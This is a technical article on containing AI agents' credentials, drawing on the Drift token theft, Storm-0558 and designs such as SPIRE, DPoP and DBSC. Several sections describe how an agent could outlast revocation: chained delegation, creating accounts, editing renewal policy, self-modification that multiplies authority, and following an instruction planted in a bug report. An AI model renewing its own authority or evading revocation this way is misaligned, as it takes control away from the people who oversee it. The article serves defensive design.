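In August 2025 an intruder used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from customers of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their sales records. The stolen tokens included refresh tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

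The intruder had started months earlier. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of the security firm Mandiant, which investigated. From March to June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its source code. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for customers' connections.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens against Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August. The intruder exported large volumes of records and searched them for more credentials, including passwords and cloud access keys. On 9 August it also read email in a very small number of Google accounts. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access token and refresh token for Drift.

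Twelve days passed between the first known use and the revocation. In that period, a 15-minute access token would have expired and been replaced 1,152 times without stopping an intruder who held a working refresh token. But Larsen and colleagues don't give the tokens' lifetimes or count the intruder's renewals, so their report doesn't show how much renewal contributed to the theft.

Drift was still in service, so rotating refresh tokens might have exposed the intruder's copies. Once the intruder had used a customer's refresh token, Drift's next attempt to use it would have triggered the reuse alarm. A one-day maximum age for refresh tokens would have helped only if the intruder couldn't return for newer ones, and Mandiant dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September.

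Salesloft also replaced the client keys that Drift used to identify itself, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens together. It couldn't do this for customers who had connected Drift with ordinary API keys, so they had to revoke those keys themselves at each service.

### Absolute caps

An absolute cap is a final time beyond which no chain of renewals can extend an authority. If the authority starts at time s and the cap is M, the issuer sets the expiry of each new credential to

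the earlier of (now + T) and (s + M)

This breaks the induction, because the issuer no longer grants credential n+1 for every n. Suppose the engineer caps the coding agent's authority at six and a half hours, which lets a six-hour task run half an hour late. A token renewed at 18:20 lasts only ten minutes, and the issuer refuses all renewals from 18:30. The thief who took the agent's last refresh token at 17:55 now has at most 35 minutes of access.

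Kerberos, a login protocol common in company networks, has had such a cap for decades. A renewable Kerberos ticket carries an end time and a later renew-until time. Before the end time, the holder can exchange the ticket for a new one, which can't run past the renew-until time. The issuer may check at each renewal whether anyone has reported the ticket stolen. By default, Windows networks set the two limits at 10 hours and 7 days, so a thief who keeps renewing an unreported ticket can use it for at most a week.

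How well the cap works depends on what is needed to start a new series of tickets. A person whose ticket has reached its renew-until time has to log in again. But a program often has a keytab, a file containing its long-term key, and can use it to start a new series at any time. The cap then doesn't limit the program or anyone who copies the file.

Issuers can cap refresh tokens in the same way, by making each replacement inherit the original's end time. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft guidance on OAuth for browser-based applications requires this whenever the first refresh token has a fixed expiry. Microsoft gives these applications refresh tokens that last 24 hours, and replacements keep the original end time. Lodderstedt and colleagues ask only that refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity, which does not end a series that stays in use.

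A cap doesn't reduce the damage an agent can do while the task is still running. At 10 calls a second, an agent can make 234,000 calls in six and a half hours, slightly more than the whole task needs. The cap protects mainly against forgotten authority, such as that of an agent that keeps running after its owner has stopped the task (case d).

In Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a program can take on a role, which gives it temporary credentials for up to 12 hours. If it uses those credentials to take on another role, the new session lasts at most one hour. This limit applies to each session separately, so it doesn't cap the total time a program can keep its access. If two roles may each take on the other, a program can alternate between them and get a new hour each time. A company that relies on the limit therefore also has to check its roles for loops.

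### Delegation can restart the clock

Agents pass work to other agents, and each transfer can extend an authority that should have ended. Suppose the engineer refuses the coding agent's next renewal at 13:02, so its last token runs out at 13:15. At 13:14 the agent exchanges that token for one that a sub-agent can use, and the issuer gives the sub-agent a full 15 minutes. The sub-agent does the same just before its own token expires. With every exchange at the last moment, d exchanges stretch one token's lifetime to

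(d + 1)T

Four exchanges extend access from 15 minutes to 75, and the last token works until almost 14:15. With one agent active at a time, that allows 45,000 calls instead of 9,000. If nothing limits d, the chain is equivalent to self-renewal, even though each credential has a different name on it.

A token can also have several child tokens. If every agent starts two sub-agents, four rounds of exchange lead to 16 agents, which together could make 144,000 calls in their final 15 minutes.

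The remedy is to prevent a child's credential from outliving its parent's. The issuer gives the child's credential a full lifetime or the time left on the parent's, whichever is shorter. No descendant can then last beyond the first token's expiry, however many exchanges take place. OAuth's standard for token exchange leaves the new token's lifetime to the issuer, so a company has to add this rule itself.

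The rule makes sub-agents renew more often. For example, a sub-agent that starts at 13:14 gets eight and a half minutes, because the coding agent's newest token expires at 13:22:30. To continue, it needs a token derived from the coding agent's next one. But once the issuer refuses to renew the coding agent's token, every agent below it stops by the time that token expires, and nobody has to track them down.

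This is more complicated when more than one agent delegates to the same agent. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in the LangGraph framework, and this happened in 13 of them. Suppose a testing agent works for the coding agent and also for a release agent that another engineer approved. If the coding agent loses its authority, the testing agent should still be able to work for the release agent.

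Liu and colleagues treat separate approvals as alternatives, so an agent keeps its authority as long as one unbroken path of delegations leads back to a root. Withdrawing a delegation stops exactly those agents for which every path from a root goes through it. Counting an agent's parents isn't enough to identify them. If the coding agent starts a helper and both delegate to a third agent, that agent has two parents, but both paths go through the coding agent.

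If both engineers withdraw their approvals at once and the system evaluates each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other approval still stands, so the testing agent keeps running with no valid approval. The system has to remove both delegations before it looks for surviving paths.

Delegation can also cross into another company, as it did in 8 of the 25 combinations. A revocation that reaches only the first company's agents misses agents at other companies that depend on them. A limit on the child's lifetime covers those agents without a revocation message, but only if the other company's issuer enforces it.

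### Renewal by a roundabout route

An agent that cannot renew its own credential may still be able to obtain equivalent authority. If it can create accounts, it can create one with the same permissions and use that when its token expires. If it can edit the renewal policy, it can remove the condition it is about to fail. The coding agent can deploy software, so it could release a program that continues its work under the deployment service's credential.

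The Drift intruder similarly added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs) while it had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. A guest account can remain usable after the owner has closed the intruder's original way in. During the clean-up, Salesloft stopped using outside collaborators and personal access tokens for access to its GitHub account.

A company can look for indirect routes to self-renewal by listing the agent's current permissions and what each would let it obtain, then repeating the process for whatever the agent could obtain. The agent can renew itself indirectly if any of these paths leads to lasting authority without a decision by someone outside its control. The search has to include software changes, because an agent that can change the issuer's code effectively controls the issuer's policy.

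Agents that modify themselves add another route, because they can write changed versions of themselves, run several versions side by side, or restore an old one. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, show how this can multiply authority even when every new version passes inspection. In their example, an agent that may spend 100 units and run one process at a time produces two successors, each harmless by itself. Under a rule that evaluates each successor separately, each receives the original grant, so together they can spend 200 units and run two processes. If one may read sensitive data and the other may send data outside, together they can also send sensitive data outside, which nobody approved.

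Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger that no version of the agent can alter. It gives each version a fresh identity, which depends on its parent and a serial number as well as its code. When an agent splits, the ledger ends the old version's authority and starts its successors' authority in a single step. The successors share what the old version had left. For an original grant B, the ledger maintains

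amount already spent + sum of what all active versions may still spend ≤ B

If the agent has spent 30 of its 100 units before it splits, its successors share at most 70. Restoring an old version doesn't restore its budget, because the restored version gets a new serial number and the spending stays on record. If someone revokes an ancestor, its descendants lose their authority, including any that were offline, because the service checks the ledger before each action.

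An absolute cap can pass to successors in the same way. If the coding agent's authority ends at 18:30, the authority of any version it creates should end then too. A successor gets more time only through a new approval from outside the agent's line of descent.

A further theorem rules out self-certification by showing that records from a new version, or from anything it controls, cannot make that version active on their own. Activation also requires evidence from at least one independent source and a decision by the outside authority that runs the ledger. Zhu and Wang define independence by who controls the source, so a reviewing program that the agent controls doesn't count, whatever it is called.

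The theorem follows closely from its assumptions, which include an accurate record of who controls whom, approvals that the agent can't forge, and a check on every action that matters. The researchers' prototype reads the record of control from a fixed list and doesn't verify signatures or callers' identities, so a real deployment would have to supply both. They ran 32 test decisions through two interfaces, and all came out as planned. They also connected the ledger to two existing systems for self-modifying agents, using one modified agent from each. The tests support the accounting rules but don't show whether a company could keep the record of control accurate when agents create accounts and programs all day.

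### When the root itself fails

The rules so far depend on the issuer granting only what it should. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that during a 2026 incident at OpenAI, a refresh service issued a valid administrator token that it should have refused.

A stolen signing key is worse than a wrong decision by the issuer, because the thief can make tokens without the issuer's approval. The hacking group Storm-0558 obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign tokens for consumer accounts. From 15 May 2023, it used tokens forged with this key to read email at about 25 organisations, including government agencies. The lifetime Microsoft set for genuine tokens didn't constrain the group, because a forger can choose any expiry date.

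Microsoft describes the key as inactive, but its services still accepted signatures made with it. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the mail system's developers assumed that a software library checked which kind of account a key was for. The library checked only the signature, so the mail system accepted business-account tokens that the group had signed with the consumer key.

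Nobody has established exactly how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said that a copy had probably leaked in an April 2021 crash dump (a snapshot of a failed program's memory). In March 2024 it added that it hadn't found any crash dump containing the key. Its leading explanation was still that staff errors let the key leave the protected signing system, and that the group reached the key through an engineer's account.

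A customer reported unusual access to its mail on 16 June, a month after the forgeries began. Microsoft's analysts first thought the group was stealing genuine tokens from infected computers, until they found authentication data in the mail system that didn't match any token in the login system's logs. Other issuers could make this comparison routinely by recording every token they sign and having verifiers report a sample of the tokens they receive. A correctly signed token with no matching record would point to forgery.

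The attack ended when Microsoft stopped its services from trusting the key. For forged tokens, the T in the v × T bound is the time until verifiers reject the signing key, which may be years. Signing keys therefore need their own expiry dates that verifiers enforce, and each key should work for as few services as possible.

### Does every outside root need another root?

One objection is that an outside root only moves the problem. The coding agent depends on the issuer, the issuer's key depends on the administrators who installed it, and the administrators depend on whoever gave them their accounts. If the agent can't certify itself, the argument goes, neither can the issuer, and no final authority exists to end the chain.

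In practice, the chain ends with something that people accept without further proof. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, verifiers know the root keys in advance from a source outside the system. Zhu and Wang likewise assume that someone has approved the outside authorities before the ledger starts. Neither scheme can verify that these first choices were right.

Containing the coding agent requires a trust root that the agent can't control, even if someone else could corrupt it. The chain of trust above the issuer can be long, provided it doesn't lead back to the agent. For example, if the company lets the agent maintain the issuer's software, the agent can change the issuer's rules for approving renewals. The agent is then renewing its own credentials again, even though the issuer runs on a separate machine with a separate key.

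The objection is right that the risk moves upwards, but arithmetic shows when the move is worthwhile. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents that can renew themselves, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being taken over in a year. On average, attackers take over 10 agents a year, and nothing stops those agents from renewing. If the company adds an outside issuer that refuses to renew any compromised agent, but the issuer itself has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a year, the average is still 10 agents a year. However, all 10,000 are now compromised at once, about once in a thousand years.

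The outside root therefore has to be harder to compromise than the agents. If the issuer's chance of compromise is 1 in 100,000, the average drops to one agent every ten years. An issuer can plausibly be that much safer because it runs a small program that rarely changes, accepts a narrow range of requests and doesn't act on instructions in documents it reads. A company that uses a language model to judge renewals loses part of this advantage, since the model may read text that the agent wrote.

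## Renewal based on attesting the workload

A genuine refresh token doesn't show which program sent it. Instead of renewing for anyone who has one, an issuer could require attestation, which is evidence of what is running and on which machine. This evidence comes from the platform that runs the program, such as the operating system or the cloud provider. An agent can't easily fake it because the agent normally doesn't control that software.

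SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards for identifying programs this way, and SPIRE is software that implements them. SPIRE gives each program, or workload, a short-lived identity document called an SVID. An SVID can be an X.509 certificate, which is bound to a private key, or a JWT, a signed string that works as a bearer token.

An SVID gives a program's name but doesn't list what the program may do, so the repository's server has to keep its own record of which names may write.

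### How a program gets its SVID

A SPIRE server signs all the SVIDs for an organisation or department. Each machine, or node, runs a small background program that SPIRE calls an agent. "Node agent" is a clearer name, because the program has nothing to do with AI.

Suppose the coding agent runs in a container on a machine rented from AWS. Before noon, an administrator creates a registration entry for it on the server. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, an entry contains the name the program will receive, a parent that determines which machines may run it, and one or more selectors, which are properties the program must have. The coding agent's selectors might be a particular Unix user and container image.

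Next, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the node agent proves which machine it is on, a step called node attestation. It gets a signed description of the machine, called an instance identity document, from AWS and sends it to the server. The server checks with AWS whether the document is valid, may look up more facts about the machine, and then gives the node agent its own SVID.

The node agent uses that SVID to fetch the registration entries that apply to its machine. It generates the keys, sends signing requests to the server, and stores the SVIDs the server returns. The coding agent's SVID is therefore ready before the coding agent requests it.

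At noon the coding agent connects to the node agent through a local socket, a channel that exists only inside the machine, and workload attestation begins. The node agent gets the caller's process number from the operating system's kernel, looks up that process's user and container image, and compares them with the entries. If they match, the node agent gives the coding agent the SVID. The coding agent never presents a password. KubeDojo's *Workload Identity with SPIFFE/SPIRE* explains that the local socket makes the exchange much harder to intercept or imitate over a network.

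### Renewal, and what deleting an entry does

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Lifetime of a program's X.509 SVID | 1 hour |
| Lifetime of a JWT SVID | 5 minutes |
| Lifetime of the node agent's own SVID | 1 hour |
| Lifetime of the server's signing key | 24 hours |
| When the node agent renews X.509 SVIDs | Halfway through their lifetime |
| How often the node agent asks the server for changes | Every 5 seconds |

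The lifetimes come from SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, and the other two settings come from SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. An administrator can set a different lifetime for each entry, so the coding agent could keep its usual 15-minute lifetime. However, the server reference's sample configuration gives X.509 SVIDs a six-hour lifetime. Copying it would give the coding agent a credential that lasts as long as its whole task.

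The node agent handles renewal by itself. It attests the coding agent when the coding agent calls. But a call for X.509 SVIDs opens a lasting connection, and replacements can arrive over it without a new inspection of the process. Each renewal does require a registration entry and a node agent that the server still accepts. A program that uses JWTs makes a separate call for each one, and the node agent attests the program every time.

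Suppose the engineer has an administrator delete the coding agent's entry at 13:02. The server reloads its entries and the node agent polls for changes every five seconds, so the deletion normally reaches the node agent within about ten seconds. But the SVID already in the coding agent's memory is still correctly signed. TrueFoundry, which sells a platform for running AI agents, calls deletion a "per-instance kill switch" but adds that instances stop receiving SVIDs at the next rotation. If the coding agent's certificate was renewed at 13:00 with the default lifetime, it lasts until 14:00, long enough for 34,800 more calls. With a 15-minute lifetime, it lasts until 13:15.

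The engineer has a faster option, because an SVID is only a name. If she removes that name from the repository server's list of permitted writers, the coding agent's next write fails even though its SVID is still valid. She has to do this at every service the agent can reach, but deleting the registration entry covers any she forgets.

SPIRE also lets an administrator give an entry an expiry time, but the server reference describes this setting as "a data management feature and not a security feature". It schedules the removal of an old record, and the description doesn't tie the end of an SVID to it. Setting the coding agent's entry to expire at 18:30 therefore may not impose an absolute cap.

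Some operators want programs to keep working through a long failure of the SPIRE server. The agent reference describes an availability target for this, which must be at least 24 hours. The SVID's lifetime must exceed the target by at least 12 hours, so it must be at least 36 hours. With a 24-hour target, the node agent replaces the SVID when 24 hours remain. A coding agent with a 36-hour SVID could make between 864,000 and about 1.3 million calls after its entry disappeared.

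### How the node agent renews its own identity

Node agents also need new SVIDs, and the way they get them comes close to self-renewal. Documentation on pkg.go.dev for an older version of SPIRE's API describes a call that renews a node agent's SVID. The caller must present its active SVID, which it received either at attestation or at the latest renewal. An intruder who took over the node agent could therefore have renewed its identity indefinitely without proving anything new about the machine.

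SPIRE's developers later closed part of this gap. Version 1.10.0 requires node agents to renew by attesting again if their attestation method supports it, according to a copy of the release notes on NewReleases (*github spiffe/spire v1.10.0*). A copy of SPIRE's source code on Code Maven includes an error for node agents that try to renew the old way when they should attest again.

| Evidence about the machine | Needed again at renewal? | What an intruder in control of the machine can do |
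|---|---|---|
| Join token | No, it works once | Renew with the node agent's current SVID |
| AWS identity document | No, SPIRE accepts it once for each machine | Renew with the node agent's current SVID |
| Machine certificate | Yes, a new signature with its key | Sign again while the certificate is valid |
| Kubernetes projected token | Yes, a current token from the cluster | Use new tokens for as long as the cluster issues them |

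A join token is a secret that an administrator generates for one machine. SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* explains that the server checks the token once, and the node agent's SVID then rotates automatically as long as the agent and server stay in contact.

The AWS identity document is weak evidence for repeated checks. Defakto's *AWS Identity Document*, from a company that sells its own SPIFFE-based product, points out that any program on the machine can read the document's signature, and that a thief can replay it from anywhere while the machine keeps running. Azure's equivalent resists replay better. According to Defakto's *Azure IMDS*, each attestation includes a fresh random number, so the server rejects a replayed one. Defakto's *X.509 Proof of Possession* describes the same protection for machine certificates, where the node agent signs a random number that the server has just chosen.

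Fresh evidence may not come from outside the machine. A new signature shows that somebody has the certificate's key now, but an intruder who has copied the key from a file can produce one as easily as the node agent can. The machine certificate therefore fails the evidence test, one of the four tests of an outside root, against anyone who controls the machine. The Kubernetes token does better because a separate system has to issue each new one and can stop doing so.

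Re-attestation also changes how an administrator removes a node agent. SPIRE has separate commands to evict an agent and to ban it. An evicted agent can return by attesting again, and since version 1.10.0 it can do so without restarting. Eviction is enough to remove a machine that joined with a join token, because the token works only once. A compromised machine that can attest again will return within moments unless the administrator bans it.

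### From a cluster token to a cloud credential

Many companies attest programs using evidence their platform already produces, instead of using SPIRE. In workload identity federation, a cloud provider accepts a signed token from an outside platform and gives the program a temporary cloud credential. The company then has no permanent cloud key to store on the machine, where malware like Shai-Hulud 2 would look for it.

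Suppose the coding agent needs an AWS credential to deploy and runs in Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes runs the agent in a pod (a group of containers that start and stop together) under a service account (an identity for programs).

Kubernetes writes a projected token to a file inside the pod and replaces the token before it expires. The cluster signs the token, which names the service account, the pod, an expiry time and the one service meant to accept it, in this example AWS's token service. Teleport's *workload attestation* includes a sample configuration that requests a lifetime of 600 seconds, and notes that this is the shortest Kubernetes supports.

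The coding agent reads the file and sends the token to AWS with the name of the role it wants. AWS checks the token's signature against the cluster's published public key, its expiry time, its intended recipient, and whether the role's policy allows this service account. If all the checks pass, AWS returns a temporary credential, which lasts one hour by default and can be as short as 15 minutes. When the credential expires, the coding agent repeats the exchange with whatever token is then in the file.

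In this exchange, the platform attests that the pod belongs to the service account, and the policy defines what that account may have. The exchange does not check whether the task is still open.

The two lifetimes also add up. Suppose the engineer deletes the pod at 13:02, just after Kubernetes has put a new token in the file, and that someone has copied the token. The cluster no longer considers the token valid, and a service that asked the cluster would find out. But AWS checks only the signature and the contents, so the copy works until it expires. If the platform token lasts Tp and the cloud credential lasts Tc, access can continue for up to

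Tp + Tc

With a 10-minute platform token and a one-hour cloud credential, the total is 70 minutes, or 42,000 calls at 10 a second. Cutting the cloud credential to 15 minutes reduces the total to 25 minutes, or 15,000 calls. The platform token can't be shortened because it is already at its minimum lifetime.

Other exchanges also check the platform's current state. In HashiCorp's *AWS Auth Method*, a machine sends its AWS identity document to Vault, the company's program for storing and handing out secrets. Vault verifies the signature, checks with AWS that the machine is running, and returns a Vault token. It rejects a document from a machine that AWS has shut down. Defakto's version stores the result of the check for up to three minutes, so it can accept a stopped machine for that long.

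AWS can also supply the evidence for an exchange in the other direction. Defakto's *AWS Web Identity Token* uses a signed token that AWS issues to a program so that services outside AWS can recognise the program.

### Trusted execution environments

In SPIRE, the node agent relies on the operating system's kernel to report which program is calling. An intruder who controls the kernel can make it report anything. A trusted execution environment reduces this dependence on the kernel. It is a part of a processor's memory, or a whole virtual machine, that the processor encrypts so that the surrounding operating system can't read it.

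When such an environment starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code loaded into it, called a measurement. Before renewing a credential, the issuer sends a random number. The processor signs that number together with the measurement and the program's public key, using a key that the processor's manufacturer has certified. The issuer compares the measurement with a list of approved programs and, if it matches, issues a credential tied to that public key.

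This blocks an important form of case (b). An intruder who controls the kernel can stop the coding agent or cut its network connection, but can't read its private key or run a different program under its name. The issuer now relies on the processor's manufacturer instead of the kernel. It also relies on whoever approves measurements, since a bad program that is carelessly approved will pass attestation.

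The measurement covers the code at the time it was loaded. Suppose that at 12:50 the coding agent reads a bug report containing the planted instruction "delete the old files first" and follows it. The program hasn't changed, so the measurement at 13:00 is the same as at noon. A more secure processor would make the measurement more certain but wouldn't change it.

An operator could include the agent's standing instructions and list of tools in the measurement, so that renewal fails if someone alters them. She can't include the bug reports, web pages and source files the agent will read during the task, because nobody knows their contents in advance. A coding agent also writes and runs programs. The measurement may cover the interpreter that runs a script but not the script itself, which didn't exist when the environment started.

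The language model often runs outside the container. If the coding agent sends its prompts to a model provider's service, attesting the container shows which program sends them, but not which model answers them. The provider could replace the model, and the agent could then behave differently with no change in the container.

SPIRE has the same limit. CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes SPIRE's checks as covering the infrastructure and how a program came to be installed on it. The checks therefore provide useful evidence of where a program came from, but not of how it behaves.

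### The five cases

**(a) The token is copied elsewhere.** With SPIRE, a thief who copies both an X.509 SVID and its private key can't renew from another machine, because the node agent answers only on its local socket. A copied JWT works for up to five minutes by default. A projected token gives weaker protection because a thief can exchange it for a longer-lived cloud credential.

**(b) An attacker controls the host.** The result depends on how much the attacker controls. An attacker who can run programs only as a different user doesn't match the coding agent's selectors, but one inside the agent's container, running as the same user, matches them all. An attacker with full control of the machine can take the SVID of every program registered there. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion in which the attacker used node-level access to get cloud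 and cluster credentials.

SPIRE limits what an attacker gains by taking over one machine, because the server sends each node agent only the registration entries for its own machine. If a company runs 500 programs on 50 machines, with 10 on each, the attacker gets 10 identities. If the company registers every program for every machine to make scheduling easier, the attacker gets all 500. After the administrator bans the node agent, the SVIDs it has already obtained still work until they expire.

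**(c) The agent itself acts outside its task.** Attestation doesn't help. SPIRE renews the agent's SVID because the right program is running on the right machine.

**(d) The owner has stopped the task but the agent is still running.** The process still matches its selectors, so by default it keeps its identity. Deleting its entry would end that identity, but an entry often covers every program of the same kind. If 200 coding agents share one service account and one entry, deleting the entry ends the identity for all of them. The company can avoid this by creating an entry for each task, with a selector that only that task's container matches, and having the task tracker delete the entry when the task closes. The agent must not be able to set that selector or edit the tracker.

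**(e) The party that grants renewal is compromised.** An intruder who controls the SPIRE server can create entries and sign an SVID for any program. A copied signing key alone is less useful, because the server uses each key for 24 hours by default. SPIRE also has commands to prepare a new signing key, switch to it and remove the old one from the set that verifiers trust.

Attestation evidence can also fail, even if the server is not compromised. NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.14.6* lists a fix for a flaw that let an attacker who controlled any AWS machine impersonate another during node attestation.

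### Workload identity for AI agents

Programs that run briefly and in large numbers were a problem for workload identity before AI agents arrived. In 2020, the payments company Block, then called Square, was giving SPIFFE identities to serverless functions. A serverless function is a program that a cloud provider starts on demand and may stop seconds later, on machines where the customer can't install a node agent.

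SPIRE can serve such programs by placing an SVID and its private key in a cloud provider's secret store. This weakens the link between the identity and the running program, because the node agent no longer inspects the process that uses the SVID, and anyone allowed to read the secret gets the identity. A company that hosts its AI agents on serverless platforms would face the same trade-off.

TrueFoundry gives every running copy of an AI agent its own attested credential and ties that credential to a stable identity for the agent as a whole. If 20 copies of a coding agent are running and one deletes files, the company can identify that copy from its logs and deregister only that one. With a shared key, it would have to replace the key for all 20.

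An attested identity still doesn't show whose task an agent is doing. One group working on that question is Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), part of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth. WIMSE is designing credentials that programs can carry across different platforms. A workload identity token (WIT) names a program and its public key. With each request, the program also sends a workload proof token (WPT), which it signs with the matching private key. The SPIRE agent reference lists SVIDs in the WIT format as an experimental feature, off by default.

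Token Protocol Explorer's *klrc aiagent auth*, a third-party walk-through, shows how these parts could work together. Alice, a user, gives a task to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents. The orchestrator has already obtained an SVID from SPIRE and exchanged it for a WIT at an authorization server. It then gets a token that records Alice's delegation, and another for a sub-agent. The sub-agent obtains another token, bound to the tool server it needs, and calls that server with its delegated token and a WPT.

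This separation lets the authorization server refuse new tokens under Alice's delegation if she cancels her task, while SPIRE keeps renewing the orchestrator's identity for other people's work. That would deal with case (d) without deleting a registration entry, provided the tool server requires both kinds of evidence and the authorization server is notified of the cancellation. It helps less with case (c), because a sub-agent that has read a planted instruction can request a tool that Alice's delegation covers and sign the request with its own key, and every token in the chain will be valid.

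## Renewal tied to a device's hardware key

Attestation ties renewal to a particular program. An issuer can also tie it to a particular device by renewing only when it receives a signature from a private key that the device's hardware never releases. A thief who copies a token to another machine can't renew it there. The method gives much less protection against an attacker, or a misbehaving agent, that is already on the original device.

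### Proof of possession, step by step

At noon the coding agent creates a key pair. It signs its token request with the private key, which it keeps, and sends the request and the public key to the issuer. The issuer checks the signature and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.

At 12:01 the agent writes to the repository, sending the token and a proof, which is a small signed message made for this one request. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines the proof's contents as the public key, the request's type and destination address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.

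The repository's server checks the token as usual and then checks the proof. The signature must match the public key, and that key must match the fingerprint in the token. The proof's request type, address and token fingerprint must match the request, and the proof must have been created recently. The server can also store the identifiers of recent proofs to prevent reuse.

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, so it doesn't show what the agent is writing. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect the body.

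If the agent is a public client, Fett and colleagues also require the issuer to bind its refresh token to the key, and the agent must prove at every renewal that it holds the same key.

### Mutual TLS and DPoP

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and signs part of the exchange that sets up the connection. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) uses mutual TLS to bind tokens to the client's certificate. The issuer puts a fingerprint of that certificate in the token, and the server compares the fingerprint with the certificate on the connection.

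| | Mutual TLS | DPoP |
|---|---|---|
| When the client proves it has the key | When it opens a connection | At every request |
| Signatures for the coding agent's 216,000 calls | One for each connection | 216,000 |
| Main difficulty | The server must request a certificate before it sees the token | An intruder can sign proofs in advance |

A server that uses mutual TLS has to know which clients need a certificate before it sees their tokens, because the token arrives only after the connection is set up. Many companies also end the TLS connection at a proxy in front of their servers. The proxy then passes the certificate on in a header, and Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that an attacker can fake this header if the proxy lets through headers from outside. DPoP avoids both problems by putting the proof in the request itself.

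DPoP's weakness is that the client chooses the time in each proof. Suppose an intruder gets onto the coding agent's machine at 13:01, copies the agent's token and uses its key to sign 500 proofs dated over the next 14 minutes. The intruder can then leave and use the token and proofs from another machine until the token expires at 13:15. The proofs don't work with the agent's next token, because each proof contains the fingerprint of the old token.

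Proofs for renewal have no such fingerprint, so a stock of them could remain usable much longer. This matters most if the issuer binds only the refresh token and issues access tokens as ordinary bearer tokens, which DPoP allows. An intruder with a copied refresh token could keep getting usable access tokens until the proofs ran out or refresh-token rotation exposed the copy. An issuer can prevent this by sending the client a nonce, an unpredictable value that the next proof must include.

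### Why the key belongs in hardware

Binding a token to a key helps only if a thief can't copy the key too. If the agent keeps its private key in a file or ordinary memory, malware running under the same user account can usually read it. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) concludes that software alone can't reliably stop malware from stealing a browser's login data, whatever the operating system.

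A hardware key store is a separate chip or an isolated part of the processor. Many Windows computers have one called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and Macs have the Secure Enclave. The hardware creates the key pair internally, gives out only the public key, and signs data when a program requests a signature. Malware can't copy the private key because the hardware has no command that exports it.

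*Device-Bound Session Credentials* (Birgisson and Monsen, 2023), a presentation by two Google engineers, describes hardware key protection as limited and slow. With DPoP, the coding agent's hardware would have to make ten signatures a second for six hours. If the agent signed only when it renewed its token, it would need only 47 signatures.

### Device Bound Session Credentials

Browsers now have a scheme, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), that signs only at renewal. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a bearer token that the browser sends with every later request. Malware can copy the cookie and use it elsewhere without a password. The FIDO Alliance's *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) calls this "lift and shift", and treats DBSC as the protection for cookies and DPoP as the protection for OAuth.

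*Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) is a draft from W3C, the web standards organisation. After a login, the site's response tells the browser to register a key. The browser creates a key pair, in secure hardware where it can, and sends the public key to the site, which stores it and returns a short-lived cookie.

When the cookie expires, the browser holds back its next request and contacts the site's refresh address. The site replies with a challenge, the browser has the hardware sign it, and the site checks the signature and sends a new cookie. The browser then sends the request it was holding.

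The cookie is still a bearer token between refreshes. If it lasts ten minutes, a thief who copies it has up to ten minutes of access but can't renew it.

#### Deployment and effect

Chrome has supported DBSC on Windows since early 2026. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, gives the version as 145, while Ackerman and colleagues give 146, perhaps because Google released the feature gradually. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), DBSC became generally available on 28 May and is on by default for Google Workspace customers, whose administrators can't disable it. The release also covers personal Google accounts.

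Support on Macs began with Chrome 147 and is also gradual. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the feature is listed for version 147 of Microsoft's Edge, that Apple has announced no support in Safari, and that Mozilla's position is negative. Each website also has to add the registration and refresh addresses before its users get protection.

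Ackerman and colleagues say that Google has seen "a significant reduction in session theft" in protected sessions, but they give no figure. Helme found in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that his Mac was in a control group, where Chrome had switched off the service that creates hardware keys. Google should therefore be able to measure the effect better by comparing thefts in the control group with thefts in the protected group, although thieves may change their methods once many users have protection.

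Helme's company, the web security service Report URI, offers DBSC to 10 percent of its users. His *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes how the server logged out honest users at random. In one case a refresh took 1,235 milliseconds, and the browser sent another request 205 milliseconds after the refresh began. That request carried the old cookie, which the server treated as a sign of theft. The server now accepts the old cookie until it would have expired anyway.

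Another fault silently removed the protection. Sites give browsers that don't support DBSC an ordinary cookie session so that their users keep access. But at Report URI, a page load during registration could overwrite the record of the new key, and the server, finding no key, then accepted the cookie alone. An issuer that renews agents' credentials should refuse renewal when the key record is missing, because it knows in advance which agents must have one.

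#### What DBSC leaves open

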